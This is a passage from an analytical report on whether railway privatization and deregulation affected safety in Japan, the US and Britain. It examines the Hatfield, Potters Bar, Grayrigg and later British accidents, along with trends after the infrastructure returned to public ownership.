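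The Shinkansen, Japan's high-speed network, grew from 5 percent of train-kilometres in 1971 to 18 percent in 2006, which could have distorted the results. Its only accident in the data is a derailment at 200 kilometres an hour during an earthquake in October 2004, which injured no one. Because high-speed lines are so safe, their growth would lower the average accident rate even if the ordinary lines had not improved. Evans therefore repeated the analysis for ordinary lines alone and reached the same conclusion.

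The government sold its last shares in JR West, one of the successor companies, in 2004. In April 2005 one of the company's commuter trains took a curve at Amagasaki much too fast, derailed and hit an apartment building, killing 107 people, including the driver, who had been running late. Critics blamed the company's tight timetable and the humiliating retraining it imposed on drivers who made mistakes.

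In Evans's data this is presumably one of the nine accidents recorded for 2005, with the same weight as a derailment that hurt nobody. His result can therefore be correct about the frequency of Japanese train accidents and still miss a change in their severity. He chose not to analyse deaths, partly because one accident can cause several and partly because the Japanese figures do not separate passengers from trespassers. Those are good statistical reasons, but they mean the study does not measure the risk of the kind of disaster that people fear most.

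Japan Press Weekly's *30 years after privatization of Japan National Railway, safety becomes secondary* (2017) draws the opposite conclusion from Evans. This Communist Party publication reports that Ryutaro Hashimoto, the transport minister at the time of the break-up, later expressed deep regret over the accident, but his regret is not evidence about its cause. The criticisms of JR West's management are more persuasive, because a company that competes for passengers has a commercial reason to run a tight timetable. But collisions on the state railway at Mikawashima in 1962 and Tsurumi in 1963 were even deadlier, each killing about 160 people, and one disaster in 20 years is weak evidence of whether the risk rose or fell.

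Evans's data end in 2006, before the trouble at JR Hokkaido, which runs the railways of Japan's northern island. In 2013, after a freight train derailed, the company admitted that it had left defective track unrepaired in many places, and it emerged that staff had falsified track measurements. The Japan Times' *JR Group's vaunted safety reputation falling apart* (2015), an opinion article, attributes such failures across the JR companies to their management style and to worsening frontline work. Evans's analysis stops too early to test that claim, and accident counts may reveal this kind of slow decay too late.

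The state has always held all of JR Hokkaido's shares, however, so the company's record is weak evidence of how private shareholders' pursuit of profit affects safety. JR Hokkaido serves a large, thinly populated area and loses money on most of its lines. Its record is evidence against breaking up a national railway and leaving the poorest region's railway to support itself commercially.

### The United States: railroads that ran out of money

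American railroads had got into similar trouble half a century earlier, before they were deregulated. Savage describes how price control stopped them from cutting rates to compete with trucks and barges, while the regulator made them keep running branch lines that had lost most of their traffic. Several went bankrupt, including the Penn Central, which made up a fifth of the industry. Short of money, the railroads stopped renewing their track just as heavier freight cars were coming into use. Derailments from broken rails rose sharply, and in 1969 a series of tank cars ruptured, with disastrous results for people living beside the line. These were private companies, and their accidents increased after a long decline while the government controlled their prices.

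The Staggers Act of 1980 gave railroads much more freedom to set prices and shed unprofitable lines. The rate of collisions and derailments peaked in 1978 and had fallen to a quarter of that peak by the early 2000s. According to the OECD report, *The determinants of train fatalities* (Clarke and Loeb, 2005) modelled deaths among trespassers, among people at level crossings, and among employees and passengers. In all three models, deregulation was associated with fewer deaths, and the effect tended to be statistically significant. Clarke and Loeb suspected that higher profits were the reason. But their data cover only 1976 to 1992, with about four years before the Act, and Savage shows that deaths at crossings had been falling quickly since 1967.

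The argument that profits paid for safety is plausible. Freer prices brought in more traffic and income, the railroads spent the income on track, and better track reduced derailments. Savage finds that capital spending per mile of track rose considerably from 1982, and he regards this as the immediate cause of the fall in track-related accidents during the 1980s. The railroads and their safety regulators disagreed about why the spending rose. The railroads credited their improved finances, while the regulators told a congressional hearing in 1995 that the railroads "simply had the money" to respond to inspectors' promptings.

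The timing is slightly better evidence for inspection than for spending. Accidents caused by bad track began to fall after 1978, at the same time as federal inspectors began covering many more miles. The Staggers Act came two years later, and spending rose two years after that. From the early 1980s until the mid-1990s, spending and inspection moved so closely together that Savage finds it difficult to separate their effects statistically. They probably depended on each other, since an inspector can order a bankrupt railroad to replace its rails but cannot provide the money.

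Safety also improved because railroads moved more of their freight in trains that ran as a unit from origin to destination, which meant less shunting of individual cars. Most collisions and derailments happen in yards and sidings, and shunting fell from 30 percent of train-miles in the mid-1970s to about 11 percent. Savage judges that this explains only part of the improvement.

*Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation* (Savage, 2004) includes a comparison group, which Evans's studies lack. It compares injuries that caused railroad staff to miss work with the same kind of injury in manufacturing, where workers face similar hazards. In 1973 railroads had the lowest injury rate of the four industries studied. Their rate rose rapidly through the 1970s, began to fall in 1980, and was again the lowest by the mid-1990s. Trucking and aviation, which Congress deregulated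 at about the same time, did not show this rise and fall. This makes it less likely that a general improvement in workplace safety explains the railroads' recovery, and is consistent with the view that their finances made the difference. But injury counts depend on what employers report, as Network Rail's did.

Deregulation could still have caused deaths outside the railway. Evans cites a 1989 study by Kenneth Boyer, which found that deregulation had moved a small amount of freight from rail to road. Trucks are more dangerous than trains, so total casualties rose slightly. Congress had deregulated both rail and trucking in 1980, and Boyer could not tell which reform had caused the shift.

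Private owners were not solely responsible for the American recovery either. When the Penn Central failed, Congress nationalized it as Conrail, which began to make a profit in 1981 and remained government-owned until 1987. The government therefore owned the main freight railroad in the Northeast for most of the 1980s, while accidents were falling fastest.

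## Tracing one accident: the Hatfield derailment of 2000

Evans's accident counts could look good while Britain's rails were wearing out. On 17 October 2000 a rail shattered under a London to Leeds express travelling at 115 miles an hour round a curve at Welham Green, just south of Hatfield. The locomotive and the first two coaches stayed on the track, but the rest came off. The buffet car hit two supports for the overhead wires, and four people in it died. More than 70 people were injured.

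We can examine Wolmar's belief that the derailment would not have happened under British Rail by starting from the broken rail and working back to the people who could have replaced it, slowed the trains or seen the danger. At each step we can ask what those people knew and what they stood to lose by acting.

### How the rail broke

The official investigators concluded that the rail broke and then fragmented because it contained many fatigue cracks. The cracks had started at the gauge corner, the upper inside edge of the rail. This fault, called gauge corner cracking, is a form of rolling contact fatigue, the damage that passing wheels gradually do to steel.

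Roger Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* explains how a rail begins to crack. A wheel rests on a very small area of rail, so the pressure there is high. On a curve, the axles tend to point towards the curve's centre. If the suspension is too stiff to let them turn, the wheels also push and drag lengthwise along the rail. Steel springs back from moderate loads, but when the pressure and drag together are too great, each passing wheel deforms the surface slightly and permanently, until it eventually cracks.

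The cracks start as hairlines that an inspector may not be able to see. They run at a shallow angle a few millimetres below the surface, and the metal above them can flake away (spalling). If nobody removes the damaged steel, the cracks turn downwards and grow faster. Kemp attributes this to the way rails cool during manufacture, which leaves the outer layer compressed and the core under tension. A crack therefore grows slowly until it reaches the core, then quickly until too little sound steel remains to carry a wheel.

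Bob Hazell, who writes about track for the magazine *Rail Engineer*, explains that such a break is unusually dangerous because gauge corner cracks form close together. Many rails snap fairly cleanly, but one badly affected by these cracks can shatter and leave the wheels with nothing to run on. *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023), a local history by the North Mymms History Project, reports that at Hatfield the first 35 metres of rail broke into more than 300 pieces, the next 44 metres held, and another 54 metres then disintegrated. That history relies heavily on Adrian Gray's book *East Coast Main Line Disasters* (2013).

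The rail was only five years old. Engineers had laid it in 1995 to replace rail from 1982, using a heat-treated steel that Railtrack, the track's owner, chose for most renewals because it wore slowly. Hazell notes that this steel was also more brittle, so cracks grew faster in it than in ordinary rail, and that the industry did not fully understand this at the time. A rail's age was therefore a poor guide to its condition. The trade journal Railway Gazette reported that engineers found the same cracking in rail that had been in service for less than a year.

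### Why inspectors could miss the cracks

An ultrasonic tester sends pulses of sound into the rail and detects the echoes from cracks. The probes in use in 2000 pointed mainly at the centre of the rail head, and Hazell explains that they often missed defects near the edge unless these were large. Cracks close together could also mask one another. Where the surface had spalled, the probe could not keep contact with the steel and might give no reading. The investigators found spalling at Hatfield up to 5 millimetres deep and 100 millimetres long, so the worst of the rail was probably the hardest part to test. The industry changed its standards after the accident to require engineers to act on rail they could not test.

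The track was also hard to inspect by eye. Staff from Balfour Beatty, the maintenance contractor, checked the Welham Green curve every week. But an express train came into view only four seconds before it reached them, so they often looked at the rails from the path beside the track.

British Rail had not solved this problem before the sale. Towards the end it had one ultrasonic test train for the whole country. Staff on foot could not find many of the faults the train reported, and many track engineers stopped trusting it.

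Weak inspections do not fully explain the derailment, because engineers had found the defect at Welham Green long before the rail broke.

### Twenty-one months of warnings

Prosecutors later told a court that the faulty rail had been identified 21 months before the derailment, in about January 1999. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report* states that the rail industry's own inquiry, led by the retired railway engineer John Mitchell, found evidence that Railtrack had known of the cracks for two years. The World Socialist Web Site (2001), relaying a draft leaked to the *Financial Times*, adds that ultrasonic tests had shown serious fatigue and that replacing the track within six months had been proposed.

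Most of the later dates in the table come from Gray's account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1998 or January 1999 | Engineers identify the defect at Welham Green |
| May 1999 | Railtrack's head of track warns that unskilled work is causing more rails to break |
| Late 1999 | A cracked rail at Durham alarms Railtrack's engineers |
| December 1999 | A letter warns that Railtrack's track specification does not guard adequately against this type of fatigue |
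| Early 2000 | A review of the whole East Coast Main Line ranks Welham Green among its highest priorities, and managers plan to start work there in May |
| Spring 2000 | Engineers call the work urgent and bring it forward to April |
| 28 April 2000 | The new rail arrives, after the week set for fitting it |
| Summer and autumn 2000 | Work at nearby Hatfield overruns, and managers suggest dates as late as early 2001 |
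| 17 October 2000 | The old rail shatters |

The new rail lay beside the old one for nearly six months. After the derailment, Railtrack said it had planned the replacement for November, whereas Gray's account gives dates in the new year. Either way, the company meant to run trains over the cracked rail for at least several more weeks.

Railtrack could have slowed the trains, which would have reduced the force on the weak rail and the harm if it broke. At 20 miles an hour, the limit Railtrack later imposed at many suspect sites, a train has about 3 percent of the energy it has at 115. But Hazell notes that managers postponed the work without taking any precaution in the meantime.

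Gray takes the reason from the official investigators, who found that Railtrack's decisions favoured performance, that reducing train delays was its most important target, and that its managers were markedly reluctant to impose speed limits. The Office of Rail Regulation, as ORR was then called, published the investigators' final report in July 2006. According to the trade magazine Building, the report urged the industry to assess risks more carefully, especially when deciding not to act. Under a procedure introduced after the accident, managers must review the risk whenever they postpone a renewal.

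### Who was paid for what, and who understood the track

British Rail had done most of this work within one organization. After the sale, Railtrack owned the track and decided when to renew it, but one contractor, Balfour Beatty, inspected and maintained it, and another carried out the renewals. Separate companies owned and ran the trains, so the people who chose the suspensions and wheels did not work for the company whose rails the wheels damaged.

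Railtrack had to compensate train operators for delays its track caused. A speed restriction at Welham Green would have cost it money from the first day, whereas the cracked rail cost almost nothing until it broke. The maintenance contracts of the time mostly paid a fixed price, so a contractor could keep what it saved by doing less. Hart and colleagues describe this problem. Kemp adds that the track needed far more maintenance than anyone had expected at privatization or budgeted for in the contract with Balfour Beatty.

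A customer can limit such savings by checking the contractor's work, but Railtrack had passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to its contractors. The manager responsible for compliance and engineering on this part of the network told investigators that he found discussions of track work at Hitchin too technical to follow. The manager responsible for quality standards admitted, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety", although the job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety.

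The final report found that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty.

Railtrack also lacked a national record of its defects. Each maintenance contractor had its own system, and some counted individual cracks while others counted clusters or the length of track affected. Hazell writes that nobody knew how much of the network had the same fault until engineers across the country searched their separate databases on the night of the derailment.

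### Broken rails and the regulators

The growing number of broken rails nationwide was a warning sign before the derailment. It rose 42 percent, from about 670 in 1994, when Railtrack took over the track, to 952 in 1999–2000. Railway Gazette also reports that breaks per million train-miles had been trending upward since 1989 and climbed rapidly to 2.92 in 1998–99.

In 1999 the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, served a prohibition order on Railtrack after a steep increase in broken rails. In August 1999 Tom Winsor, the economic regulator, told the company that the increase was "clear evidence of failing asset management". A year later he said the number of broken rails was prima facie evidence that Railtrack had breached its licence. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Track record*, Winsor reported two months before the derailment that Railtrack had tolerated large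 numbers of defects and performed significantly worse than comparable networks.

Even so, the count probably understated the danger. Engineers blamed many of the breaks on an older fault that grows from impurities inside the steel, although rails made since the mid-1970s contained very few impurities. The two kinds of break look alike to an untrained eye, and Hazell thinks many of these rails had actually failed from rolling contact fatigue. If so, a growing share of breaks were of the kind that can shatter a rail, and a break was becoming more likely to derail a train. Signals passed at danger, by contrast, became less likely to lead to an accident.

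### Speed limits, court cases and administration

Railtrack imposed 81 emergency speed restrictions on its main lines two days after the derailment, and the number grew to more than 1,800 as inspectors found more cracks. According to an opinion column in Passenger Transport, Jonson Cox, the operations director, brought in a 20-mile-an-hour limit at suspect sites nationwide with little consultation. He had come from a water company and had one month's experience of railways. Railtrack restricted trains so widely because it could not tell which cracks were dangerous, though it had earlier been too slow to restrict them at one known site.

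The disruption lasted more than a year, and train operators lost an estimated 19 percent of their revenue in the year after the derailment. The disruption may also have caused deaths on the roads. Railway Gazette warned that passengers would return to driving, and more than twice as many people died on the roads on an average day as had died at Hatfield. Nobody seems to have calculated how many extra road deaths followed.

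The cost of the disruption and of replacing so much rail contributed to Railtrack's collapse. In October 2001 the company went into administration, a form of insolvency, at the insistence of the transport secretary, Stephen Byers. Network Rail took over the track the following year.

Prosecutors did not bring charges until 2003, when they charged five managers, Balfour Beatty's maintenance division and Network Rail (as Railtrack's successor) with manslaughter and breaches of safety law. The manslaughter charge against Network Rail failed before the trial, and in July 2005 the judge instructed the jury to acquit on all the remaining manslaughter charges. English law at the time made it hard to convict a large company of manslaughter, because prosecutors had to prove the guilt of a senior individual who could be identified with the company. In this case, the relevant decisions were spread across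 two companies and many people.

Balfour Beatty then pleaded guilty to breaking safety law, and in September the jury convicted Network Rail of the same kind of offence. The judge fined Balfour Beatty £10 million, later reduced to £7.5 million, and Network Rail £3.5 million. One estimate put the cost of the disruption to the British economy at £6 million a day, which was more than Network Rail's fine.

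The collapse of Railtrack was a far heavier penalty for its shareholders than any fine. An owner who understood the risk would have had a strong commercial reason to slow the trains at Welham Green. But Railtrack did not know how likely its cracked rails were to break, so this incentive had little effect. Financial incentives can only make an owner careful about dangers that its managers recognize.

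### Weighing the explanations

Two days after the derailment, Railtrack's chief executive, Gerald Corbett, blamed the structure of the industry. He said the railway "was ripped apart at privatisation" and that its new structure was not designed to make it as safe as possible or to cope with a huge increase in passengers. He had an interest in blaming the industry's design rather than his company's management, but his remarks contain two explanations that can be tested against the evidence.

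Increased traffic can't fully explain the rise in broken rails unless each train was also doing more damage. More trains make rails fatigue faster, but Railway Gazette's rate of breaks per train-mile, which already accounts for the number of trains, also rose.

Some trains probably were harder on the rails. The suspension of the Hatfield train's coaches resisted the turning of the axles more than twice as stiffly as that of British Rail's 1970s coaches. The locomotive could pull with a force of 190 kilonewtons, compared with 80 for each of the two power cars on the previous generation of express trains. Older trains had also worn away tiny surface cracks in the rails before they could grow, and newer trains did this less. Grinding machines can also remove light cracking, but Railtrack had reduced British Rail's already small grinding capacity. By the late 1990s it had one machine, which was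 in the country for only part of the year.

British Rail ordered these trains while it was state-owned. Its researchers had studied rolling contact fatigue in the 1970s, but Kemp reports that it never asked the designers of its trains to take the problem into account. That omission was as much British Rail's as the designers'. Kemp acknowledges that train design contributed, though his account puts much of the blame on government and the structure of the industry. It may be biased, because he was engineering director at the firm that designed and built the locomotive.

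There is better evidence that separation contributed to the accident. Railtrack received the warning about Welham Green and its own engineers ranked the site as urgent, so the problem was not, as people often imagine, a warning lost between two companies. But separation left some of Railtrack's managers unable to judge technical work, spread the records of similar defects across several contractors, and divided responsibility for the wheels from responsibility for the rails. Kemp describes how engineers under British Rail could bring all the parties together to find the least bad compromise, and how strict commercial relationships later prevented this. Nobody was sure whether the train operator or the track owner should keep wheels greased on curves, and after the accident many of the lubricators were found not to be working.

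Even Kemp thinks an industry can be split up safely if people manage the separation well. He points to airlines, airports and air traffic controllers, which are separate organizations but together have a very good safety record. On Britain's railway, he argues, no organization below the Department for Transport had overall responsibility for both wheels and rails.

The design of the contracts most directly explains the missing speed restriction. Railtrack had to pay compensation for delays, which gave it a measurable daily reason to keep trains running fast, and it had no similarly strong reason to slow them down. A government could write the same contract for a track company it owned, and the incentive would be much the same if managers had to meet the same targets.

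There is less direct evidence against private ownership. Railtrack had already obtained the new rail, so it did not leave the old one in place to save the price of the steel. The profit motive may well explain why it had so few grinding machines and engineers, but the effect of that motive is hard to separate from ignorance, since Railtrack failed to see the benefits of grinding. Kemp concludes that the business model devised for the privatized track could never have supported the maintenance the track needed. That is a criticism of how the government financed the sale, and a state-owned company on the same budget would have had the same difficulty.

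Weak oversight is at most a partial explanation. The regulators saw the national trend and objected to it strongly. They could not have known from a national count which rail would break, and Railtrack itself did not have a reliable list of dangerous sites. But if they had insisted in 1999 on a single register of defects, with a speed limit at every site awaiting urgent renewal, they might have prevented the derailment.

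Lord Cullen devoted a chapter of his second report on the Ladbroke Grove collision, published in September 2001, to the implications of privatization. He recommended an industry safety body independent of Railtrack and a separate organization to investigate accidents. These recommendations led to RSSB and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch. He did not recommend returning the railway to state ownership. His remedies address unclear responsibility, and they also fit what the investigators found at Hatfield.

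Contract design and a badly managed separation together explain the decisions at Welham Green better than private ownership does. Both were part of how the government carried out the sale, so it is fair to say that the privatization of British Rail contributed to this accident. But a private company with its own engineers and different contracts might not have made the same mistake.

### From one rail to the whole network

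There is a very strong case that managers could have prevented these deaths. Fitting the new rail in the spring would have removed the one that broke, and a low speed limit would have made four deaths very unlikely. RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield* similarly concludes that the industry had warnings about this location and collectively failed to act on them.

It is less certain whether British Rail would have acted. It had its own experts on rail fatigue, and it did not have to compensate outside companies for a speed restriction. But British Rail was also in charge in 1967, when a broken rail caused a derailment at Hither Green that killed 49 people. Derailments caused by broken rails killed only two people between then and Hatfield.

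Hatfield is also weak evidence of how often broken rails would cause deaths under private ownership. If broken rails caused one major fatal derailment in the 27 years from 1967 to 1993, and the risk stayed the same afterwards, the chance of at least one more in Railtrack's first six and a half years would have been about 21 percent. Hatfield is one of the nine fatal train accidents that Evans counts, and that total is slightly below the earlier trend.

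The broken-rail counts are much better evidence that the track was deteriorating. If breaks happened independently, the rise from 670 to 952 would be about seven times its standard error of roughly 40. Broken rails vary more than that from year to year, partly because cold weather causes more of them, but chance is a poor explanation for so large a rise. The higher figure was also avoidable on a busy railway, since better rail management had cut it to 68 by 2021–22. However, not all of the increase should be attributed to privatization, because the rate per train-mile had been rising for about five years when Railtrack took over, and that trend would have predicted part of the increase.

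## Checking the reverse change: British rail infrastructure back in public hands

If private ownership made Britain's track more dangerous, ending it should have made the track safer. Doctors use the same reasoning when they stop a drug to see whether the patient recovers. The railway suits this check fairly well because, although the government changed almost everything about British Rail at once in the 1990s, later governments have undone those changes one at a time since 2002.

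Railtrack lost ownership of the track in a crisis, which weakens this check. After Hatfield, any owner would have been pressed to replace cracked rails and inspect them better, so an improvement after 2002 does not prove that shareholders had been the problem. Faults that persisted after private ownership ended are more informative, since they probably had some other cause.

### Undoing the sale in stages

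Network Rail took over from Railtrack in October 2002. It had no shareholders to pay, but it was legally a private company, and private contractors maintained the track until Network Rail brought that work in-house in 2004. In 2014 official statisticians classed Network Rail as part of the public sector. This mainly affected the national accounts, moving more than £30 billion of debt onto the government's books.

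Passenger services took longer to return to public ownership. Valerie Vaz MP's *Railways Bill* explains that the Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act 2024 transfers privately run services to public hands as their contracts expire. According to Railway PRO's *Profound changes through the UK Railways Act*, South Western Railway was the first to transfer under the Act, in May 2025, and more than half of the operators were publicly owned after West Midlands Trains followed in February 2026.

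| Date | Step | What remained of the 1990s design |
|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Network Rail replaces Railtrack | Maintenance contractors, private train operators, separation of track and trains |
| 2004 | Network Rail takes maintenance in-house | Private train operators, separation |
| 2014 | Statisticians class Network Rail as public sector | The same |
| From May 2025 | Passenger operators return as contracts expire | Separation |
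| Expected in 2027 | Great British Railways combines track and passenger trains | Private freight companies, and passenger companies that run without a government contract |

The last step needs a new law. The Department for Transport's *Railways Bill* describes Great British Railways as a publicly owned "directing mind" for the network. Ministers introduced the bill to the House of Commons in November 2025 and to the House of Lords in June 2026, and UK Parliament's *Railways Bill* page still listed it as a bill on 17 November. Rail Technology Magazine expects the new body about twelve months after the bill becomes law, so opening it in 2027 leaves little room for delay.

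Railway-News' *Government Officially Enshrines GBR Public Ownership in Legislation* reports that in June 2026 the Commons added a requirement to the bill that Great British Railways stay publicly owned, so selling it would take another Act. Some supporters of public ownership are still unhappy. The campaign group We Own It argues in *Read our letter to Heidi Alexander* that the bill would overturn the 2024 Act's principle that train operators must be wholly publicly owned.

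The separation of track from trains, which contributed to the Hatfield derailment, has therefore lasted more than twenty years longer than private ownership of the track. We can learn something from the record since 2002 about the role of shareholders and contractors, but very little yet about running track and trains together again.

Safety regulation will change least. Under the bill, ORR will keep its responsibility for health and safety, while its wider role shifts towards advising the transport secretary. Britain is not going back to a state railway that largely polices itself. Andrew Hall, RAIB's chief inspector, attributes much of the past twenty years' improvement to keeping the regulator, the accident investigator and the industry independent of one another, with "a little bit of inbuilt conflict".

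### Potters Bar and Grayrigg

Two derailments, one before the change and one after, allow a closer comparison. Both happened at points, the movable rails that let a train pass from one track to another. A set of points has two tapered switch rails that slide sideways together, kept a fixed distance apart by stretcher bars bolted between them. If the bars fail, one rail can move towards the wrong position, and the two rails then guide a train's wheels in different directions.

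On 10 May 2002 a train crossed faulty points at Potters Bar, north of London, at 97 miles an hour. The points moved beneath it, and the fourth carriage broke away and wedged under the station canopy. Seven people died. Railtrack, which was in administration, still owned the track, and a private contractor, Jarvis, maintained it.

Staff last inspected and tested these points on 1 May, and a patroller walked over them the day before the accident, according to *Potters Bar Derailment Investigation* by the forensic engineering firm Hawkins. Jarvis suggested sabotage. RSSB's inquiry considered that highly unlikely and pointed to flawed maintenance, but after three years it had found no conclusive evidence of any one cause, Public Finance reported in *Inquiry finds flawed maintenance most likely cause of Potters Bar train crash* (2005). The railway inspector Bushell (2022), in *20 years on*, is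 more definite and blames poor installation, maintenance and inspection. Prosecutors charged both Jarvis and Network Rail, as Railtrack's successor, under safety law.

On 23 February 2007 a London to Glasgow express derailed at 95 miles an hour on points near Grayrigg in Cumbria. One passenger died, and 28 passengers and two crew members were seriously injured. This time Network Rail, which had no shareholders, maintained the points with its own staff rather than a contractor.

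RAIB's *Derailment at Grayrigg* (2008) identifies three failures and concludes that all three were necessary for the accident. First, the bolts holding one stretcher bar came undone. Second, staff had left a gap of about 8 millimetres between two rails instead of the specified 1.5, so once the bar failed, passing wheels struck the loose switch rail and the repeated blows broke the remaining bars. Third, nobody inspected the points on Sunday 18 February. A supervisor had agreed the previous Monday to include them in his inspection that day, but he forgot.

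Two measuring trains recorded signs of the damage, on 12 and 21 February, but no repair followed.

### What changed between the two derailments, and what did not

The condition of points probably improved. After Potters Bar, the Railway Inspectorate surveyed points with the type of stretcher bar later involved at Grayrigg (the bars at Potters Bar were a different, adjustable kind). Inspectors found defects in 51 percent of 62 sets in May 2002, 43 percent of 87 that November, and 13 percent of 134 in the winter of 2004–05. If the samples were random, the fall from 43 to 13 percent is about five times its standard error. But by that winter Network Rail had just taken over maintenance and the whole industry had been worrying about stretcher bars for more than two years, so we cannot tell how much the new employer contributed.

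Network Rail still did not know how often these joints came loose. A maintenance team that found a loose nut tightened it and usually recorded nothing, because no work remained to be done. In the 20 days up to 24 February 2007, staff reported 36 loose stretcher-bar components across the network. In three days the following week they reported 78, a daily rate about 14 times as high. Network Rail's engineers thought the increase might reflect earlier underreporting or the sudden attention after the accident. Either way, the earlier figure was a poor measure of how many components were loose.

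Responsibilities were also unclear within Network Rail. After Potters Bar, the company had drawn up a chart that made track engineers responsible for designing stretcher bars and signal engineers responsible for adjusting and inspecting them. RAIB found that local staff did not always know how these duties were divided. The head of track engineering, whose department had professional responsibility for points, did not think he was in charge of their whole design. Evans's worry about disputes at the boundary between organizations evidently applies to departments too.

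Taking maintenance in-house even removed a safeguard. While contractors did the work, first Railtrack and then Network Rail required specialists to visit every contract area every four weeks, examine a sample of the equipment and compare what they found with the contractor's records. Network Rail withdrew this procedure in December 2004, after deciding to do the maintenance itself, and no longer required routine checks by people independent of the maintenance staff. None of its audits in that part of Cumbria and Lancashire in the 18 months before the derailment examined the railway's physical condition.

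The old checks would have had some chance of catching a badly set gap, whether a contractor or an employee had left it. They were no guarantee, since they were in force when the Potters Bar points failed. A manager might think them unnecessary for employees, who have less reason than a fixed-price contractor to exaggerate how much work they have done, but employees also forget things. After Grayrigg, Network Rail brought independent checks back.

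Profit is a poor explanation for the Grayrigg derailment. The design of the points was more than 35 years old, and RAIB's calculations indicated that the bolted joint could not be relied on to withstand normal traffic. British Rail, Railtrack and Network Rail had all depended on frequent inspection to make up for this weakness. The regulator, ORR, treated Network Rail much as it would have treated a company with shareholders. It served two formal improvement notices on Network Rail, which appealed against the second.

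### The accident record after 2002

Evans continued his count of fatal train accidents to the end of 2019.

| Period | Preventable by full train protection | Other fatal train accidents | All, per billion train-kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 4 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 1992–1996 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1997–2001 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2002–2006 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2007–2011 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2012–2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
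| 2017–2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the two accidents after 2001, Potters Bar and Grayrigg, only Grayrigg happened under Network Rail. Extending British Rail's trend, a decline of 5 percent a year, gives about 12 fatal accidents between 2003 and 2019. Even a decline of 8 percent a year, which is consistent with the old data, would give about four. The railway clearly did better than expected from British Rail's record.

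It is much harder to credit this to the change of owner. The accident rate had already fallen by about three-quarters between the late 1980s and 1997–2001, and most of that fall came while private companies were taking over or running the railway. Evans fits a single steady decline of 7.4 percent a year to the entire period since 1967. By 2002 accidents were so rare that a further change in the trend would be nearly impossible to detect.

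Rail safety was also improving elsewhere in Europe. In a companion study summarized by PACTS, a British transport safety charity, Evans estimates that the fatal accident rate across 30 European countries fell by 78 percent between 1990 and 2019. His British trend implies a larger fall, of nearly 90 percent, over the same years. Most of Britain's improvement could therefore have come from technology and methods that European railways shared.

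The automatic brakes that became compulsory in Railtrack's time probably account for part of the British fall, since the accidents that train protection could have prevented stopped after 2001. New carriages probably helped as well. At Grayrigg eight of the nine vehicles went down an embankment and five turned onto their sides, yet only one person died. RAIB partly credits the train's laminated windows, strong couplings and tough body. Evans counts only fatal accidents, so an accident in which a sturdier train prevents every death drops out of his count. His figures are only weak evidence that newer carriages save lives. They show 4.3 deaths per fatal accident in newer carriages and 5.0 in older ones, a difference that chance could explain.

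A private leasing company owned that train, and a private operator ran it. Some of the safety while Network Rail owned the track therefore came from equipment that was still privately owned.

### Carmont and after

The long run without a fatal train accident ended on 12 August 2020 at Carmont in Aberdeenshire. Heavy rain washed stone from a drain onto the track, and a passenger train hit the stone and derailed, killing three people. Carillion, a private contractor working for Network Rail, had not built the drain properly. Network Rail had taken routine maintenance in-house but still contracted out much of its construction. A public owner has to check its contractors' work, just as Railtrack should have checked Balfour Beatty's.

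In October 2024 two trains collided head-on near Talerddig in Wales, and a passenger died. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) records that Transport for Wales Rail, which the Welsh government owns, operated both trains on Network Rail's track. Public bodies therefore ran both the trains and the track. The line had the modern European train control system, according to RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25*. But the rails were slippery, and the equipment that drops sand to help the wheels grip did not work, so one train slid past where it should have stopped.

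On 19 June 2026, a train from Corby ran into the back of a stationary one at Elstow. Its driver died, and more than 160 passengers were hurt. According to White's *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*, the train passed a red signal at 58 miles an hour, sped up, and then braked ten seconds before the impact. RAIB is still investigating why. Evans's list contains no fatal collision after the mid-1980s in which a train passed a red signal and hit another ahead of it on the same track.

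Three fatal accidents in under seven years do not yet show that the railway has become more dangerous. Evans put the average in 2019 at 0.17 a year. At that rate, about 1.2 would be expected in seven years, and three or more would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time. The three accidents also have little in common. They are very weak evidence about the transfer of train operators under the 2024 Act, since only the Elstow collision happened after the transfer began.

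Evans's series leaves out people who work on the track. In April 2020 a train killed a track worker at Roade in Northamptonshire, the third such death in less than twelve months, according to RAIB. Network Rail has since largely stopped relying on lookouts to warn colleagues of approaching trains and now closes the line for more of the work. RAIB finds that this has made the work safer, although another worker died at Radlett in March 2026. Network Rail had employed its own maintenance staff for about fifteen years before making this change, so direct employment did not bring the change about quickly.

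In his review of 2025–26, Hines describes safety as broadly stable. He is most impatient about trains taking junctions too fast, a danger that the track owner and train operators have to control together. A train almost overturned at Spital Junction, near Peterborough, in 2022, and an almost identical incident happened there a year later. Hall hopes that Great British Railways will make such shared risks easier to manage, but he warns that in many large organizations, departments work in isolation from each other.

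### Ownership, in-house maintenance and money

The British reversal gives little support to the claim that shareholders were the main source of danger. Accidents were falling before the shareholders left and kept falling afterwards. Several of Railtrack's failings also reappeared without them. In 2024 a passenger train derailed at Grange-over-Sands when an embankment collapsed. RAIB found that several parties had known for years about a problem with flood water there, had communicated badly, and had let a temporary fix become permanent. These failings resemble those behind the Hatfield derailment, which happened under Railtrack. But nothing in the record suggests that removing the shareholders did any harm, which should reassure anyone who feared that a company without them would grow careless.

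The case for in-house maintenance is stronger but still incomplete. Broken rails, which the track owner controls much more directly than collisions, became far rarer in the two decades after Hatfield. By employing maintenance staff directly, Network Rail regained the engineers and knowledge that Railtrack had passed to its contractors, and this plausibly helped. But new methods of grinding and testing rails were introduced in the same years and may explain some of the improvement. Grayrigg also shows that a track owner needs someone independent to check the bolts just as much when it employs its own maintenance staff as when it hires contractors.

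The effect of ownership is hardest to separate from that of money, because the two changed together. Network Rail could borrow with a government guarantee, which Railtrack's shareholders could not offer, and its debt by 2014 suggests how much it used that guarantee. ORR's *April 2026 newsletter* (2026) puts the cost of operating the railway at £26 billion a year, nearly half of it from the government, and reports that total spending was 21 percent higher than a decade earlier. Those figures cover far more than safety. Still, a private owner with the same guarantee and budget might have replaced many of the same rails.

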